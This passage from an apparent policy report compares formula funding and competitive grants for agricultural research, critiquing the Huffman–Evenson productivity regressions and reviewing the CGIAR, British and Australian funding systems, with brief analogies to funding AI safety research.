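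Universities also take part of each competitive grant for buildings and administration, known as indirect costs. The National Research Initiative allowed them to add 25% to a project's direct cost, so a $100,000 grant left $80,000 for research. Formula funds carry no such charge, and 97% of the appropriation reaches the stations. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of formula funds, because formula research also needs laboratories and electricity, which other budgets pay for.

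### What the stations received

Huffman and Evenson break down the stations' revenue by source. The main figures are below, in millions of 2000 dollars, adjusted for the rise in research costs.

| Source | 1980 | 1990 | 2003 | Change, 1980–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatch and other formula funds | 285.2 | 222.5 | 160.4 | −44% |
| State appropriations | 1,051.5 | 1,197.7 | 1,002.2 | −5% |
| Special grants | 22.6 | 54.1 | 64.3 | +185% |
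| National Research Initiative grants | negligible | 27.2 | 52.3 | |
| Grants and contracts from other USDA agencies | 57.4 | 67.5 | 95.5 | +66% |
| Grants and contracts from other federal departments | 158.6 | 196.3 | 383.9 | +142% |
| Industry, commodity groups and foundations | 174.1 | 286.5 | 345.0 | +98% |
| All revenue, including sources not listed | 1,893.6 | 2,178.0 | 2,291.4 | +21% |

Huffman and Evenson report that formula funds fell by 57%, and Huffman and colleagues repeat the figure. The funds actually fell by 44%, from $285.2 million to $160.4 million. The 57% is a log difference, the natural logarithm of one amount minus that of the other, which is close to the percentage change only when the change is small. The same error understates the growth in other sources. Huffman and colleagues report an 88% rise in grants from other federal departments, but those grants grew by 142%.

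Even at 44%, the loss of purchasing power was severe, and no one voted for a cut that large. Formula funds rose by 48% in ordinary dollars between 1980 and 2003, but the price of research rose by about 164%. The stations could therefore buy less almost every year, by about 2.5% on average.

Grants and private money more than made up the difference for the stations as a whole, but programmatic funding (formula funds plus state appropriations) fell from 71% to 51% of their revenue. Competitive grants from USDA replaced only about 42 cents of each lost formula dollar, partly because more than 60% of National Research Initiative money went to other institutions. Much of the other replacement money came from departments with their own aims, such as medical research. Station directors therefore had more money in 2003 than in 1980 but less control over how it was spent.

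### The attempts to abolish formula funds

President George W. Bush's budget for fiscal 2006 proposed ending formula funding for agricultural research and replacing it with a new competitive programme for the stations. The 2007 budget proposed further cuts to formula funding, leading to its elimination, perhaps with regional competitions. That budget would also have paid universities' indirect costs in full, which Huffman and colleagues put at 45% to 55% of a project's direct costs. At 50%, about $67,000 of a $100,000 grant would be left for research.

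Congress kept formula funding, which by Benson's account still paid for about 53% of USDA's outside research in 2022. Huffman and Evenson explain this politically, arguing that every state gets a share, so nearly every member of Congress has a station to defend. They warned that concentrating the money in about 20 colleges of agriculture would weaken that support, and that the excluded universities would seek earmarks "on a grand scale".

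The record supports the warning only in part. Special grants nearly tripled in real terms while formula funds fell, and the stations received more from special grants than from the National Research Initiative in all three years where the table allows a comparison. But earmarking began 12 years before competitive grants did, and not every state that did badly in competitions turned to earmarks. In Rubenstein and colleagues' figures, New Hampshire, Wyoming and Vermont each got less than 9% of their USDA research money from competitive grants and none from special grants. Earmarks seem to have gone to states with well-placed legislators, whether or not those states had lost out on other funding.

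The latest attempt came in April 2026, when the White House proposed ending Hatch funding in fiscal 2027. In its budget, it argued that universities spend formula money on "pet projects", such as research on environmental justice and the needs of transgender people. USDA had made a similar complaint about block grants in the early 1960s. The Breakthrough Institute agrees that too little money goes to farm productivity but thinks abolition would make the shortage worse. It suggests offering extra money to stations that commit more of their Hatch funds to national priorities such as crop protection. Stations would still choose their projects.

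The House appropriations committee kept Hatch funds flat. It also kept the $325 million for agricultural extension, which the White House wanted to cut to $175 million, according to a budget table by IFAI (2026), the Indigenous Food and Agriculture Initiative at the University of Arkansas. The vote was 35 to 25, ECOP reported, but it covered the whole agriculture bill, so it is weak evidence of support for Hatch funds. In its report on the bill, the committee urged USDA to renew its five AI research institutes for five years and start planning to make them permanent. Those institutes work on AI for farming, and they are an example of how winners of competitions can come to want core funding too.

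The full House passed the bill on June 4, according to Congress Docket's *Agriculture, Rural Development, Food and Drug Administration, and Related Agency Appropriations Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version on November 10. The two chambers had not agreed on a final bill by early December, so a stopgap law that expires on December 11 was funding the programmes (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026). More than two months into the fiscal year, station directors still did not know how much Hatch money there would be.

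### A guaranteed share and a guaranteed sum

Inflation has so far done more damage than the threat of abolition. The White House has asked for deep cuts two years in a row. Its fiscal 2026 request would have cut $642 million from the agency that distributes both formula and competitive money, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and Congress left that agency with about $1.68 billion. Between 1980 and 2003, ordinary budgets did far more harm by rising more slowly than costs. The Breakthrough Institute reports that Hatch funding has kept falling behind inflation.

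A gradual loss is still easier to manage than the end of a grant. At 2.5% a year, a station loses about 22% of its buying power over a decade. Its director can plan for this by leaving posts empty when people retire and finishing the experiments already under way. A scientist whose three-year grant isn't renewed loses all of that money at once. But the scientist can apply elsewhere, while a station that depends on formula funds for half its budget has few ways to make up the loss.

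Matching money adds to the risk, because a state's obligation to match falls when its federal allotment does. This probably matters little for the system as a whole, since states spent more than six times the federal formula sum on their stations in 2003. It could matter a great deal in a state that spends little beyond the required match.

A fund for AI safety could deal with inflation by tying its payments to research salaries and the price of computing. Protecting the total from budget cuts would be harder. Hatch funds have the backing of a station in every state and of local clients the stations have served for more than a century, whereas the few institutions that do safety research outside the labs are concentrated in a handful of cities.

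## Regression studies of farm productivity

Spending records show where formula money and grants went, but not which did more good. Two studies compared farm productivity in states whose experiment stations relied mainly on formula and state money with productivity in states whose stations relied more on federal grants. Wallace Huffman, an economist at Iowa State University, co-wrote both, and the results of both favoured formula funding. Defenders of formula funding usually cite the second, which he wrote with Robert Evenson of Yale. Its best-known figure is about three times too large because of an arithmetical error, and its definition of grants limits what it can show about competition.

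### The 1994 study

Huffman and Just (1994), in *Funding, Structure, and Management of Public Agricultural Research in the United States*, found formula funding more productive than competitive grants. They describe their method in a version published in *Evaluating Agricultural Research and Productivity in an Era of Resource Scarcity*, a symposium volume compiled by Sundquist (1994). Using data from 42 states for 1973 to 1982, they ran a regression, which estimates how one quantity moves with another while holding other measured factors constant. States whose research stations drew a larger share of their budgets from federal contracts, grants and cooperative agreements had lower farm productivity in crops, in livestock and in the two combined.

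Huffman and Just cautioned readers about this result. Their test indicated that the federal share was not an independent cause. Stations where directors and department heads had more say over research had smaller federal shares, so a station's mix of funding partly reflected how it was run. Huffman and Just also left out New England, where several stations depended on formula funds more than almost any others. The shares were averages for 1970, 1975 and 1980, but USDA's competitive programme received its first money in 1978.

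Another of their findings may be more useful to a funder of AI safety. They combined the productivity figures with a 1978 survey in which 1,876 scientists rated what influenced their choice of problems. Where directors and department heads had more influence, applied research did more for productivity, but "pretechnology" research (fields such as plant genetics that lie between basic science and farm practice) did less. Pretechnology research did better where scientists gave more weight to outside signals, such as requests from farmers.

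Building a test for a known dangerous ability resembles applied research, while looking for a new alignment method is closer to pretechnology research. If the pattern from farm research also holds for AI safety, a director can reasonably assign evaluation projects, but alignment researchers should choose their own problems and keep in touch with the people who would use the results. The evidence for the pattern is one survey and ten years of farm data.

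### How the 2006 study works

Huffman and Evenson's *Do Formula or Competitive Grant Funds Have Greater Impacts* (2006) uses 1,440 observations, one per year for each of 48 states from 1970 to 1999. It regresses each state's total factor productivity on the amount of public research behind it and on who paid for that research.

Research takes years to reach farmers, so Huffman and Evenson combined 35 years of past spending into a weighted total they call research capital. A dollar has no weight in its first two years. Its weight then rises for seven years, stays level for six and falls to zero over the last twenty, forming a trapezoid when graphed. Less than 1% of a dollar's effect has arrived after three years, the length of a typical grant. About 18% has arrived after nine years and about half after fifteen. Huffman and Evenson assumed this pattern, following earlier work on research and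 productivity, rather than estimating it from their data.

With their estimates filled in, the central part of the equation is

ln TFP = ln R × (0.131 + 0.035S − 0.028S² − 0.034G + 0.040G²) + other terms

where TFP is the state's farm productivity, R is its research capital in dollars, and ln is the natural logarithm. S is the share of the station's budget that came from programmatic funding, meaning federal formula funds plus state appropriations. G is the share from federal grants, contracts and cooperative agreements. Both shares date from twelve years earlier, which Huffman and Evenson put roughly at the midpoint of the 35 years. The other terms cover research in neighbouring states, extension staff, private patents, a yearly trend and the region of the country.

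On average, S was 0.751 and G was 0.096. Putting those values into the bracket gives 0.139, so a 1% increase in research capital goes with 0.139% higher productivity. The source of money enters the equation through the bracket, so if a larger G makes the bracket smaller, each dollar of research capital raises the state's farm productivity by less.

| What changes | Estimated effect on ln TFP | 95% interval |
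|---|---|---|
| ln of the state's own research capital | 0.139 | 0.124 to 0.153 |
| ln of research capital in neighbouring states | 0.036 | 0.002 to 0.067 |
| ln of extension staffing | 0.110 | 0.068 to 0.153 |
| Programmatic share (S) | −0.099 | −0.214 to 0.016 |
| Grants and contracts share (G) | −0.431 | −0.684 to −0.179 |

The interval for the programmatic share includes zero, so the data are not enough to tell whether that share had any effect. The interval for grants and contracts is entirely below zero. Leaving out the yearly trend gives similar estimates, −0.130 and −0.402. Huffman and Evenson concluded that moving formula money into competitive grants would lower farm productivity.

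### The size of the effect

The shares in the equation run from 0 to 1, so an effect of −0.431 means that productivity is about 0.43% lower for each additional percentage point of grants and contracts. Huffman and Evenson write that one point lowers productivity by 4.3%, which is the effect of ten points. They make the same mistake with the programmatic share, giving 0.9% where the estimate implies 0.1%.

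The estimated 4.3% loss in farm productivity for each percentage point of a station's budget that comes from federal grants and contracts is implausibly large. Wisconsin's station drew 25% of its budget from these sources and Ohio's drew 2%. That difference alone would leave Wisconsin's farms little more than a third as productive as they would have been with Ohio's funding mix, yet in 1996 they were more productive than Ohio's farms.

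The slip carries into the number that matters for policy. Huffman and Evenson imagine moving ten points of a station's budget from formula funds to competitive grants, with universities taking 20% for overhead. They write that the grants share would then rise by only about 2%, and that productivity would fall by 7.6%. But a 20% charge on ten points leaves eight points for the station, and two points is what the overhead takes. The 7.6% appears to come from multiplying those two points by the mistaken 4.3% and then subtracting a gain of 1%, on the correct scale, from the ten points of formula money lost. (The gain arises because the estimate for the programmatic share is slightly negative.)

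The last two rows of this table are this report's own calculation.

| Version | Grant points reaching the station | Loss per grant point | Gain from ten fewer formula points | Net change in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huffman and Evenson's apparent method | 2 | 4.3% | 1.0% | −7.6% |
| Correct scale, two points | 2 | 0.43% | 1.0% | +0.1% |
| Correct scale, eight points | 8 | 0.43% | 1.0% | −2.5% |

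The last row is the best reading of the estimates, and it has the same direction as the effect Huffman and Evenson reported. The loss is 2.3% to 3% after allowing for the equation's squared terms and the station's slightly smaller total budget.

If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the 95% range for the 2.5% loss is about 0.1% to 4.8%. A 2.5% loss would equal one or two years of growth in most states, where farm productivity grew by between 1% and 2.4% a year over the period.

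### What counted as a grant

The study's title refers to competitive grants, but G also includes contracts, cooperative agreements, money from federal departments other than USDA, and other funds from the agency that runs the formula programme, which would include Congress's special grants. In 1980 about 63% of this money came from departments other than USDA.

The twelve-year lag in the funding shares is a bigger problem. Huffman and Evenson pair productivity in 1970 with funding in 1958, and productivity in 1999 with funding in 1987. USDA's competitive programme had no money until fiscal 1978, so G contains no USDA competitive grants for 20 of the 30 years. Huffman and Evenson cite the low success rate of the National Research Initiative as one argument against competition, but that programme began in 1990, too late to appear in their data.

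Some of the money from other departments was competitive, since the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health choose projects by peer review and both fund work at experiment stations. G is therefore a rough measure of how much a station depended on federal agencies with their own purposes. The result is better evidence about outside control of the research agenda than about competition, and it can't distinguish a well-run grant competition from a contract or an earmark.

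The equation also assumes that a dollar of state appropriations, which made up more than two-thirds of programmatic funding, has the same effect as a dollar of Hatch money. Huffman and Evenson's conclusion about Hatch funds depends on this assumption. It is reasonable, since station directors control both kinds of money, but the study doesn't test it.

### Measured against industry money

Budget shares add up to one, so a regression must leave out one source and measure the others against it. Huffman and Evenson left out money from industry, commodity groups and the sale of station products. The two negative estimates therefore mean that farms were less productive where stations got a larger share of their budget from either kind of government money and a smaller share from these private sources.

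Suppose a station's budget grows by 1% and its research capital eventually grows in proportion. If the estimates are taken literally, by this report's calculation, the state's farm productivity rises by about 0.25% when the extra money comes from industry and sales, rises by about 0.15% when it is programmatic, and falls by about 0.17% when it comes from federal grants and contracts. On the same estimates, if a station lost formula funds equal to a tenth of its budget, the state's farm productivity would fall by about 1.6%. Oddly, it would fall further if grants replaced most of the lost money.

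Grants could do harm because, as Huffman and Evenson argue, they rarely cover a project's full cost, so state-paid scientists and state money follow them into work that matters less locally. But it is hard to believe that receiving a grant typically leaves a state's farmers worse off. Part of the effect is more likely to arise because the funding shares reflect other differences between states. A station surrounded by large, prosperous farms can sell more produce and has richer commodity groups to approach. Nebraska's station drew 42% of its money from these private sources, and Connecticut's drew 5%. Strong farming may therefore bring in private money, which would make every other source look worse.

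Huffman and Just's 1994 study found that a larger share of funding from non-government grants and contracts was associated with higher productivity in crops but lower productivity in livestock and in farming as a whole, which also casts doubt on the advantage of private money.

### Differences between states

Researchers usually guard against such hidden differences with a fixed effect for each state, a separate constant that accounts for its permanent characteristics, such as soil, climate or the quality of its university. The estimates then depend only on changes within states. Huffman and Evenson instead used constants for seven regions, so their estimates still rely on comparisons between neighbouring states, such as California, Oregon and Washington, which share one constant.

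There is a case for leaving out state constants, because funding shares change slowly and the constants would have removed most of the variation needed for the study. The twelve-year gap between funding and productivity also makes it less likely that poor productivity caused a station to seek grants. But lasting differences between states affect both funding in 1975 and productivity in 1987, so the gap does not remove their influence.

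Another difficulty is that the shares enter the equation only when multiplied by the logarithm of research capital, so their estimated effect depends on the units. Huffman and Evenson would have got a different effect for the same shares if they had measured research capital in thousands of dollars. The logarithm also varies little around its average of 16, so multiplying by it does little more than rescale the shares. In practice, the regression shows that states with a larger grants share had lower productivity, but it provides little evidence on whether grants made research itself less effective.

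### Benefits that leave the state

The study judges research by the productivity of farms in the state where the research was done. Grants fund more basic biology than formula funds do, and basic findings are useful in more places. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Agricultural Research and Development* makes this point about pretechnology research, saying it should help producers in other states because the findings apply across climates and even commodities.

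If a formula project and a grant project each bring the country $10 million in benefits, but $6 million stays in the home state for the formula project and $4 million for the grant project, state productivity figures would make the grant project look a third less valuable. Huffman and Just (1995), in *Transactions Costs, Fads, and Politically Motivated Misdirection in Agricultural Research*, estimate that about 40% of the benefits of public agricultural research as a whole spill over to other states, so spillovers are large enough for such a difference to be possible.

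Huffman and Evenson include a measure of research done in nearby states with similar soil and climate. The measure isn't broken down by who paid for the research, so it can't be used to tell whether grants in one state helped farmers in another. Its estimated effect is also unstable, at 0.147 without a yearly trend and 0.036 with one.

Huffman and Just's account of hybrid corn shows that research can benefit farmers in distant states. Edward East worked on corn breeding at the Illinois station in the early 1900s but left after a dispute with the project's director over an inbreeding experiment. He moved to the Connecticut station and by 1908 had produced a high-yielding cross of two inbred lines, but the seed cost too much for farmers. Between 1916 and 1919, Donald Jones, one of East's graduate students, made the seed affordable by crossing two hybrids. The largest gains came later in the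 Corn Belt, where several heads of corn research at the state stations had at first dismissed the idea. The study's measure of neighbouring research for Iowa covers only the six surrounding states, so it leaves out Connecticut's contribution.

Huffman and Just reasonably draw a different lesson from this history. They doubt that a national panel following the views of the time would have funded East, and they credit a system in which dozens of stations could each back their own ideas. So the hybrid corn case supports local control of research money, but also shows that a state's own farm output is a poor measure of the value of the research.

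The measurement problem is extreme for safety research, because almost none of its value would appear in the place that funded it. A funder who judged institutes by local results would favour work with visible nearby users, such as advice to a national regulator.

### Who paid for the study

ESCOP, the stations' policy committee, and the Iowa experiment station helped pay for the study. Huffman and Evenson thank the directors of the state stations, who had an obvious interest in the answer, for comments at two national meetings. Both errors of scale in the paper, the 7.6% figure and the 57% fall in formula funds, also make the case for formula funding look stronger.

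None of this suggests bad faith. Huffman and Evenson disclosed the money, the journal sent the paper to two referees, and the table of estimates lets readers correct the text. Economists on all sides of agricultural research take money from funders with a stake in the results, because few others will pay for such work. The Experiment Station Committee's support is a reason to check the study's choices, especially the broad definition of grants and the lack of state constants, which influence the result most.

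### The simulation of winners and losers

An earlier working paper, *New Econometric Evidence on Agricultural Total Factor Productivity Determinants* (Huffman and Evenson, 2003), estimated how moving federal formula funds into federal grants would affect farm productivity in each state. The transfer averaged ten percentage points of station budgets, and the paper assumed that stations would receive all of the money, in proportion to their past success. Productivity would fall in 45 states and rise in three: Wisconsin by about 6%, California by 1% and Oregon by 0.5%. The largest losses, of 8% to 9%, would be in Nebraska and Alabama.

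The average change across the 48 states is a loss of about 4%. This also suggests that 7.6% is too high, because the working paper's estimate for grants was more negative than the later one (−0.701 compared with −0.431), and its simulation assumed that every dollar reached the stations.

The three winners gained partly because they would receive more money. Wisconsin's station budget rises by more than a sixth in the simulation. They also gained because, in the working paper's estimates, further grants help a station once grants pass 24% of its budget. In the 2006 study, that turning point is 43%, well above any state's average. By this report's calculation, the 2006 estimates turn Wisconsin's 6% gain into a loss of about half a percent. Huffman and colleagues nevertheless repeated the list of three winners in 2006, taking it from a book by Huffman and Evenson. A few strong states could plausibly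 gain, since they would win more of the money, but the simulation is weak evidence for this.

In a note to the working paper, Huffman and Evenson also concede that their simulation may miss some of the social benefits of moving the money, because it leaves out benefits to other states and the value of basic discoveries unrelated to farm productivity.

### Rates of return and research lags

Huffman and Evenson estimate that public agricultural research returns 49% to 62% a year after inflation. This is an internal rate of return, the interest rate at which the later benefits, discounted to the present, equal the original spending. Under their weights, which spread the benefits over 35 years, a 49% return means that an extra dollar of research brings roughly $50 of benefits.

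The figure depends heavily on when benefits begin. In a separate estimate, the USDA Economic Research Service found that its rate of return fell from 46% to 36% if benefits began two years later than assumed, and to 26% if they began six years later. The internal rate is also easy to misread as annual growth. A dollar that grew by 49% a year for 35 years would become more than $1.1 million, and nobody thinks research produces returns that large. The rate is so high because the formula assumes each early benefit can be reinvested at 49%.

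Alston, Andersen and colleagues (2010) tested choices of this kind in *The Economic Returns to U.S. Public Agricultural Research*. They used productivity figures for 48 states from 1949 to 2002 and research spending back to 1890, with a separate constant for each state. They allowed research to affect productivity for up to 50 years and estimated the shape of the lag, whereas Huffman and Evenson had imposed the trapezoid. They also allowed research to spill over between states that produce similar things, since dairy research in New York can help dairy farmers in Minnesota. On average, a dollar of a state's research brought that state $21 of benefits, or $32 when they included benefits to other states. After they corrected what they regard as a flaw in the usual calculation, these ratios became returns of 9% to 10% a year.

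Later work by the same group supports the longer lags. Alston, Pardey and colleagues (2023) argue in *Slow Magic* that many economists get the timing wrong, because research takes many years to affect productivity and then continues to do so for a long time. In *R&D lags in economic models*, Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025) compared the main lag models on long-run US farm data and preferred one that lasts 50 years, with benefits of 18 times the cost. A 2023 version of the study put the ratio at 23. Estimates can shift that much between drafts because the underlying data are thin. Andersen (2019) notes that figures on research investment are often missing, incomplete or badly measured, and that economists still dispute how to calculate the benefits.

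All of these estimates imply that public farm research is well worth its cost, but none helps to choose between formula funds and grants. Alston and colleagues classified research by who performed it, not by who funded it. Their lags weaken the 2006 comparison, because if research pays off over 50 years, a station's funding mix in a single year, twelve years earlier, poorly describes the money behind its research.

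The long lags favour long-term funding in agriculture, where a new variety has to go through breeding, trials and adoption by farmers before it affects output. AI safety research doesn't have these steps, and some evaluation results are useful within weeks. Nobody knows the lag for theoretical work on alignment, and it can't be estimated from the farm data. A funder who judged that work by its results at the end of a three-year grant could easily stop something valuable.

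### Whether anyone has repeated the test

A search found no study published from 2006 to 2026 that repeats the comparison between formula funds and grants. The economics index IDEAS lists works that cite *Do Formula or Competitive Grant Funds Have Greater Impacts*, and none of their titles suggests a repeat. The closest are a 2012 study of returns to research in 48 states, a 2016 paper on how to measure public research and extension, and a 2024 study of which universities win USDA competitive grants. A paper could still include the comparison without mentioning it in the title. The published evidence that formula funding raises farm productivity more than grants do comes from two studies that share an author, and the later study covers all ten years of the earlier one.

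A better test is now possible in principle, because the National Research Initiative's grants began in 1990 and, with a twelve-year lag, their effects would appear in productivity figures from 2002 onward. A new study could separate competitive grants from contracts and earmarks, and Hatch funds from state money. It could also give each state its own constant and measure benefits to other states separately for each funding source. Strong universities win more grants, however, and a regression on state averages can reduce that problem but not remove it.

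## Case histories of other agricultural funding systems

The regression studies all come from one country, where every station received both formula money and grants. Other systems have funded farm research differently. Donors to CGIAR, a network of international research centres, once gave mostly core funding and now tie nearly all their money to programmes and projects. Britain moved about half of its agricultural research council's budget to a ministry, which used the money to buy research from the council. Australia charges farmers a levy and matches it with public money.

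Case histories cannot isolate the effect of a funding rule, because other things changed at the same time. Aid budgets shrank while CGIAR's donors were restricting how their money could be used, and Britain's reform was followed by an oil crisis and then a government determined to cut public spending. The histories are good evidence of who made the decisions under each rule, but much weaker evidence of how the rule affected farm output.

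### CGIAR and the loss of core money

CGIAR's centres breed crops and study farming, mainly for poorer countries. Governments and foundations have funded them since 1971 through voluntary contributions, so no formula sets how much a centre will get. At first most of the money was core funding, which let a centre's director keep a breeding programme going for as long as it seemed worthwhile. According to IFPRI's *Agrifood science in transition* (2025), the international farm research system largely depended on the assumption that aid would stay stable and generous.

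Donors can now fund CGIAR in four ways. The network pools money given through Window 1 of its trust fund and divides it among its programmes. Donors who use Window 2 choose the programme, and those who use Window 3 choose the centre. Donors can also sign a bilateral agreement with a centre, usually for a particular project.

Boston Consulting Group's *CGIAR Global Asset Study* (2024) reports that more than 95% of CGIAR's funding is restricted and that money has moved from Windows 1 and 2 towards Window 3. It concluded that centres had lost much of their ability to spend beyond projects, which made it hard to maintain essential long-term assets after a programme ended. The study relied on qualitative sources because data were scarce, so this conclusion is an informed opinion rather than a measurement.

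The 95% probably includes much of the pooled money, because pooling gave centres back little freedom. CGIAR plans to assign $177 million, or 80% of the pooled funds, to programmes in 2026. Window 2 money goes where its donors have specified. CGIAR uses Window 1 money first to pay the gene banks an agreed sum, then to keep three support programmes at a minimum workable level. The other nine programmes share the rest according to how much each should contribute to CGIAR's projected impact in 2040. This last step works like a formula, but it depends on a forecast 14 years ahead, whereas the Hatch formula uses census counts.

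CGIAR's programmes also keep changing. It moved the continuing research from its 2022–24 portfolio into a new set of programmes that runs to 2030 and combines pooled, Window 3 and bilateral money (CGIAR, 2025). Breeding a crop variety and getting farmers to adopt it can easily take longer than three years, so a breeder may have to justify the same work under several programmes before farmers plant the variety. SAIFood's *The Future of CGIAR and Public-Private Partnerships*, a university blog post, also describes donors moving towards short projects. This may have slowed breeding, but tighter budgets or harder scientific problems could also explain a slowdown.

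OTA put the returns to agricultural research at typically well above 20% a year, which suggests that delaying research means losing substantial benefits. But such estimates cover agricultural research in general, so we can't use them to tell whether CGIAR's core funding had higher returns than its restricted funding.

Core funding would not have protected the centres from falling aid, though it would have let their directors choose what to cut. Aid from donor governments fell by 7.1% between 2023 and 2024, and IFPRI cites a projected fall of another 7.9% in 2025, which would bring the total to about 14% over two years.

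### Gene banks, where the money stayed protected

Gene banks store seeds and other plant material for breeders. The seeds slowly die in storage, so staff must keep testing them and growing new ones. The work costs roughly the same every year and never produces a result a donor can announce, which makes it a poor fit for project grants.

CGIAR ran a separate programme for its gene banks under the Crop Trust, an organisation that raises an endowment for crop collections. CGIAR describes the programme's aim as an endowment large enough by 2016 to pay all the gene banks' operating costs. According to CGIAR's *Funding the Genebanks* (2022), an evaluation in 2016 credited protected funding with a "marked improvement in the operations and security" of the collections and noted that centres had developed long-term plans. The Crop Trust also took over supervision of the gene banks under the programme,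 so better management may explain part of the improvement.

From 2017, CGIAR's annual financial plans included an instruction to protect gene bank funding, but they did not specify which donors' money or which activities this covered, or whether it included indirect costs, and a protected budget with such loose terms is easy to trim. In a 2020 review, CGIAR calculated the cost of essential operations. In 2022 its council considered a case for assured funding that cited the centres' duties under an international treaty on plant genetic resources. CGIAR (2023) used that case in planning the pooled funding for 2024.

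The Crop Trust describes the endowment as the cornerstone of its support for gene banks, but they still need pooled money in 2026, ten years after the endowment should have covered everything. Endowments are slow to build because they need so much capital. At a 4% annual return after inflation, paying out $1 million a year for ever takes $25 million. An external review published by Crop Trust (2025) called the organisation highly effective, but the reviewers relied on surveys, interviews and documents and did not compare it with gene banks under other funding.

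A few things in AI safety need similar upkeep, such as secret test questions that no company has trained on, or stored copies of older models for comparison. A project grant can pay to create them, but someone has to pay to maintain them every year after that.

### Britain makes the ministry a customer

Until the early 1970s, Britain's Agricultural Research Council decided for itself how to spend its government grant, most of which went to its own institutes. In 1971 Lord Rothschild, who headed a policy unit advising the Cabinet, proposed that all government-funded applied research should have a customer. A department would specify what it wanted, a contractor would do the work if it could, and the department would pay. The Spectator (1971) explained that departments would at first spend the money with the research councils but could later take their requests elsewhere. Basic research, which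 Rothschild defined as the pursuit of knowledge for its own sake, would stay outside the scheme.

Rothschild thought that the agricultural council had lost touch with farmers, food companies and the agriculture ministry. Many scientists saw his plan as a threat to their freedom. In *Rothschild reversed*, Davies counts more than 120 letters to *The Times* and over 400 formal responses, of which 58% opposed the plan and 26% supported it. The government went ahead in 1972. It transferred £10 million, or 53% of the agricultural council's budget, in stages over three years from April 1973. It set no formal conditions, but everyone understood that the ministry would use the money to commission work from the council.

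*An economic approach to … agricultural R&D in the UK* (Thirtle, Piesse and Smith, 1997) gives the council's main public income for each year. The figures here are for selected years, in millions of pounds at 1993 prices.

| Year | Council's own grant | Ministry commissions | Total | Ministry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972/73 | 142.2 | 0 | 142.2 | 0% |
| 1973/74 | 102.9 | 40.5 | 143.5 | 28% |
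| 1975/76 | 60.0 | 80.0 | 140.0 | 57% |
| 1981/82 | 72.3 | 83.4 | 155.7 | 54% |
| 1987/88 | 58.5 | 61.3 | 119.8 | 51% |
| 1993/94 | 89.4 | 36.0 | 125.4 | 29% |

Thirtle and colleagues write in their conclusion that the ministry gained control of over a quarter of the council's funding. That understates the change, because the ministry's share was already roughly a quarter in the first year.

For nearly a decade, the reform reduced the council's control over its funding but not the amount. Total funding in 1981/82 was 9% higher than before the transfer. Over the next six years it fell by 23%, with the ministry's commissions falling by 26% and the council's own grant by 19%. The grant figures exclude pensions and redundancy payments, which rose steeply as the council shrank, so the government's direct support fell by less than 19%. Institutes that depended on the ministry's commissions were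 therefore more exposed to cuts than those that depended on the grant.

### Did the customer choose the research?

In a 1979 review of its own reform, the government concluded that the arrangements "appear to have strengthened the government's R&D machinery". In an earlier House of Lords debate, a speaker suggested that most people accepted the contract principle but asked whether it was achieving its aims (Hansard, 1977).

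Auditors were less satisfied with the parallel scheme for medicine, which had moved just under a quarter of the Medical Research Council's budget to the health departments. In 1977 they found that the council, as contractor, seemed to have more control over the research than the departments that were supposed to be its customers. A parliamentary committee doubted that the departments would ever know enough biomedical science to commission it well. Ministers abandoned the scheme for biomedical research in November 1979, eight months after the favourable review, and £13.9 million went back to the science budget in April 1981.

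Davies doubts that special features of medicine explain this, because other departments also had early problems, and points instead to senior medical administrators who united to leave control with the council. After that, nobody could say who was accountable for the money, and returning it was the simplest solution. Agriculture had no such reversal. The ministry's top official told the Cabinet Office that the ministry wanted to extend the customer principle.

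But the agricultural customer may not have been demanding either. Vernon Ruttan, an economist who had studied research systems in several countries, suggested in 1982 that the ministry and the council might have settled into a cosy relationship between one buyer and one seller. The ministry had few other suppliers, so it could not easily punish poor work, and the council could not easily find another large customer. Thirtle and colleagues report a later judgement that the ministry had run the scheme poorly and that control was to return to the council, but they do not say who made this judgement.

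The ministry could redirect its research money when it had a pressing reason, which is an advantage of giving control of the money to a department with a problem to solve. Its spending on food safety research grew from £5 million in 1983/84 to about £20 million ten years later, or nearly £30 million including research on BSE, the cattle disease. Research of less immediate use to any department was harder to fund. The Scientist's *Britain Seeks Strategic Research Funds* describes a House of Lords committee's call for a separate source of money for strategic research, independent of both the academic grants and the customer scheme.

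Much alignment research falls into the same gap. It has a practical aim, so it isn't pure science, but a department that wants to know whether next year's AI models are safe to license has little reason to buy it. Evaluation research suits such a customer better, if the department has staff who can tell a hard test from an easy one.

### How the scheme ended

The customer scheme in agriculture declined over several years. The council's own grant overtook the ministry's commissions in 1989/90, and by 1993/94 the ministry supplied only 29% of the total. The council had more control over its budget, but that budget was still a fifth smaller than in 1981/82.

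By then the Thatcher government had also cut research budgets, merged the council's 18 institutes into eight and sold part of its plant breeding institute to Unilever. The council's staff fell from 6,796 in 1982 to 3,716 in 1994, and 38% of the remaining science posts were short-term. Universities won much more of the council's money, partly because the council brought its practice into line with other research councils. Thirtle and colleagues warned that the reforms as a whole had broken up teams that had taken a long time to build and could never come back together. Most of this happened after the customer scheme had been running for a decade, so budget cuts and the push for competition are more likely causes than Rothschild's rule.

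The government also decided to stop paying for near-market research, meaning work close enough to use on farms that the industry could be expected to fund it. This was expected to save about £30 million a year. Farmers and food companies would pay for the research instead, mostly through statutory bodies that collect levies on particular crops and livestock. By 1993/94 those bodies had raised only an extra £6 million. This is an early result, since several industries did not yet have a levy body, but it shows that private funding does not reliably replace public funding.

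### Australia's levy and matching grant

Australia based its system on a levy to address spillovers between farmers. OTA gives the example of a farmer who breeds a better wheat and sells the seed, but whose buyers then save some of their harvest to plant the next year. A compulsory levy makes every producer in an industry contribute.

The levies go to rural research and development corporations, one for each major industry or group of industries. For each levy dollar spent on research, the government adds another, up to 0.5% of the value of the industry's output. A corporation's board commissions research from universities, government laboratories and others. Australia's *Primary Industries and Energy Research and Development Act 1989* provides for lists of levy payers and for annual general meetings, where levy payers can question the board's spending. By 2010 there were 15 corporations,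 some owned by their industries.

*Rural research and development corporations* (2011), an inquiry report by the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent economic adviser, put combined industry and government investment through the corporations at about A$490 million a year. It put total spending on rural research at around A$1.5 billion, three-quarters of it from governments.

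If an industry's output is worth A$1 billion, the government will match up to A$5 million in levies. Each levy dollar funds two dollars of research up to that ceiling and one dollar above it. Several industries set their levies to collect exactly the maximum the government would match. The Commission objected that the rule gave producers no reason to increase their contributions. It recommended halving the ceiling over ten years and paying an extra 20 cents for every levy dollar above it.

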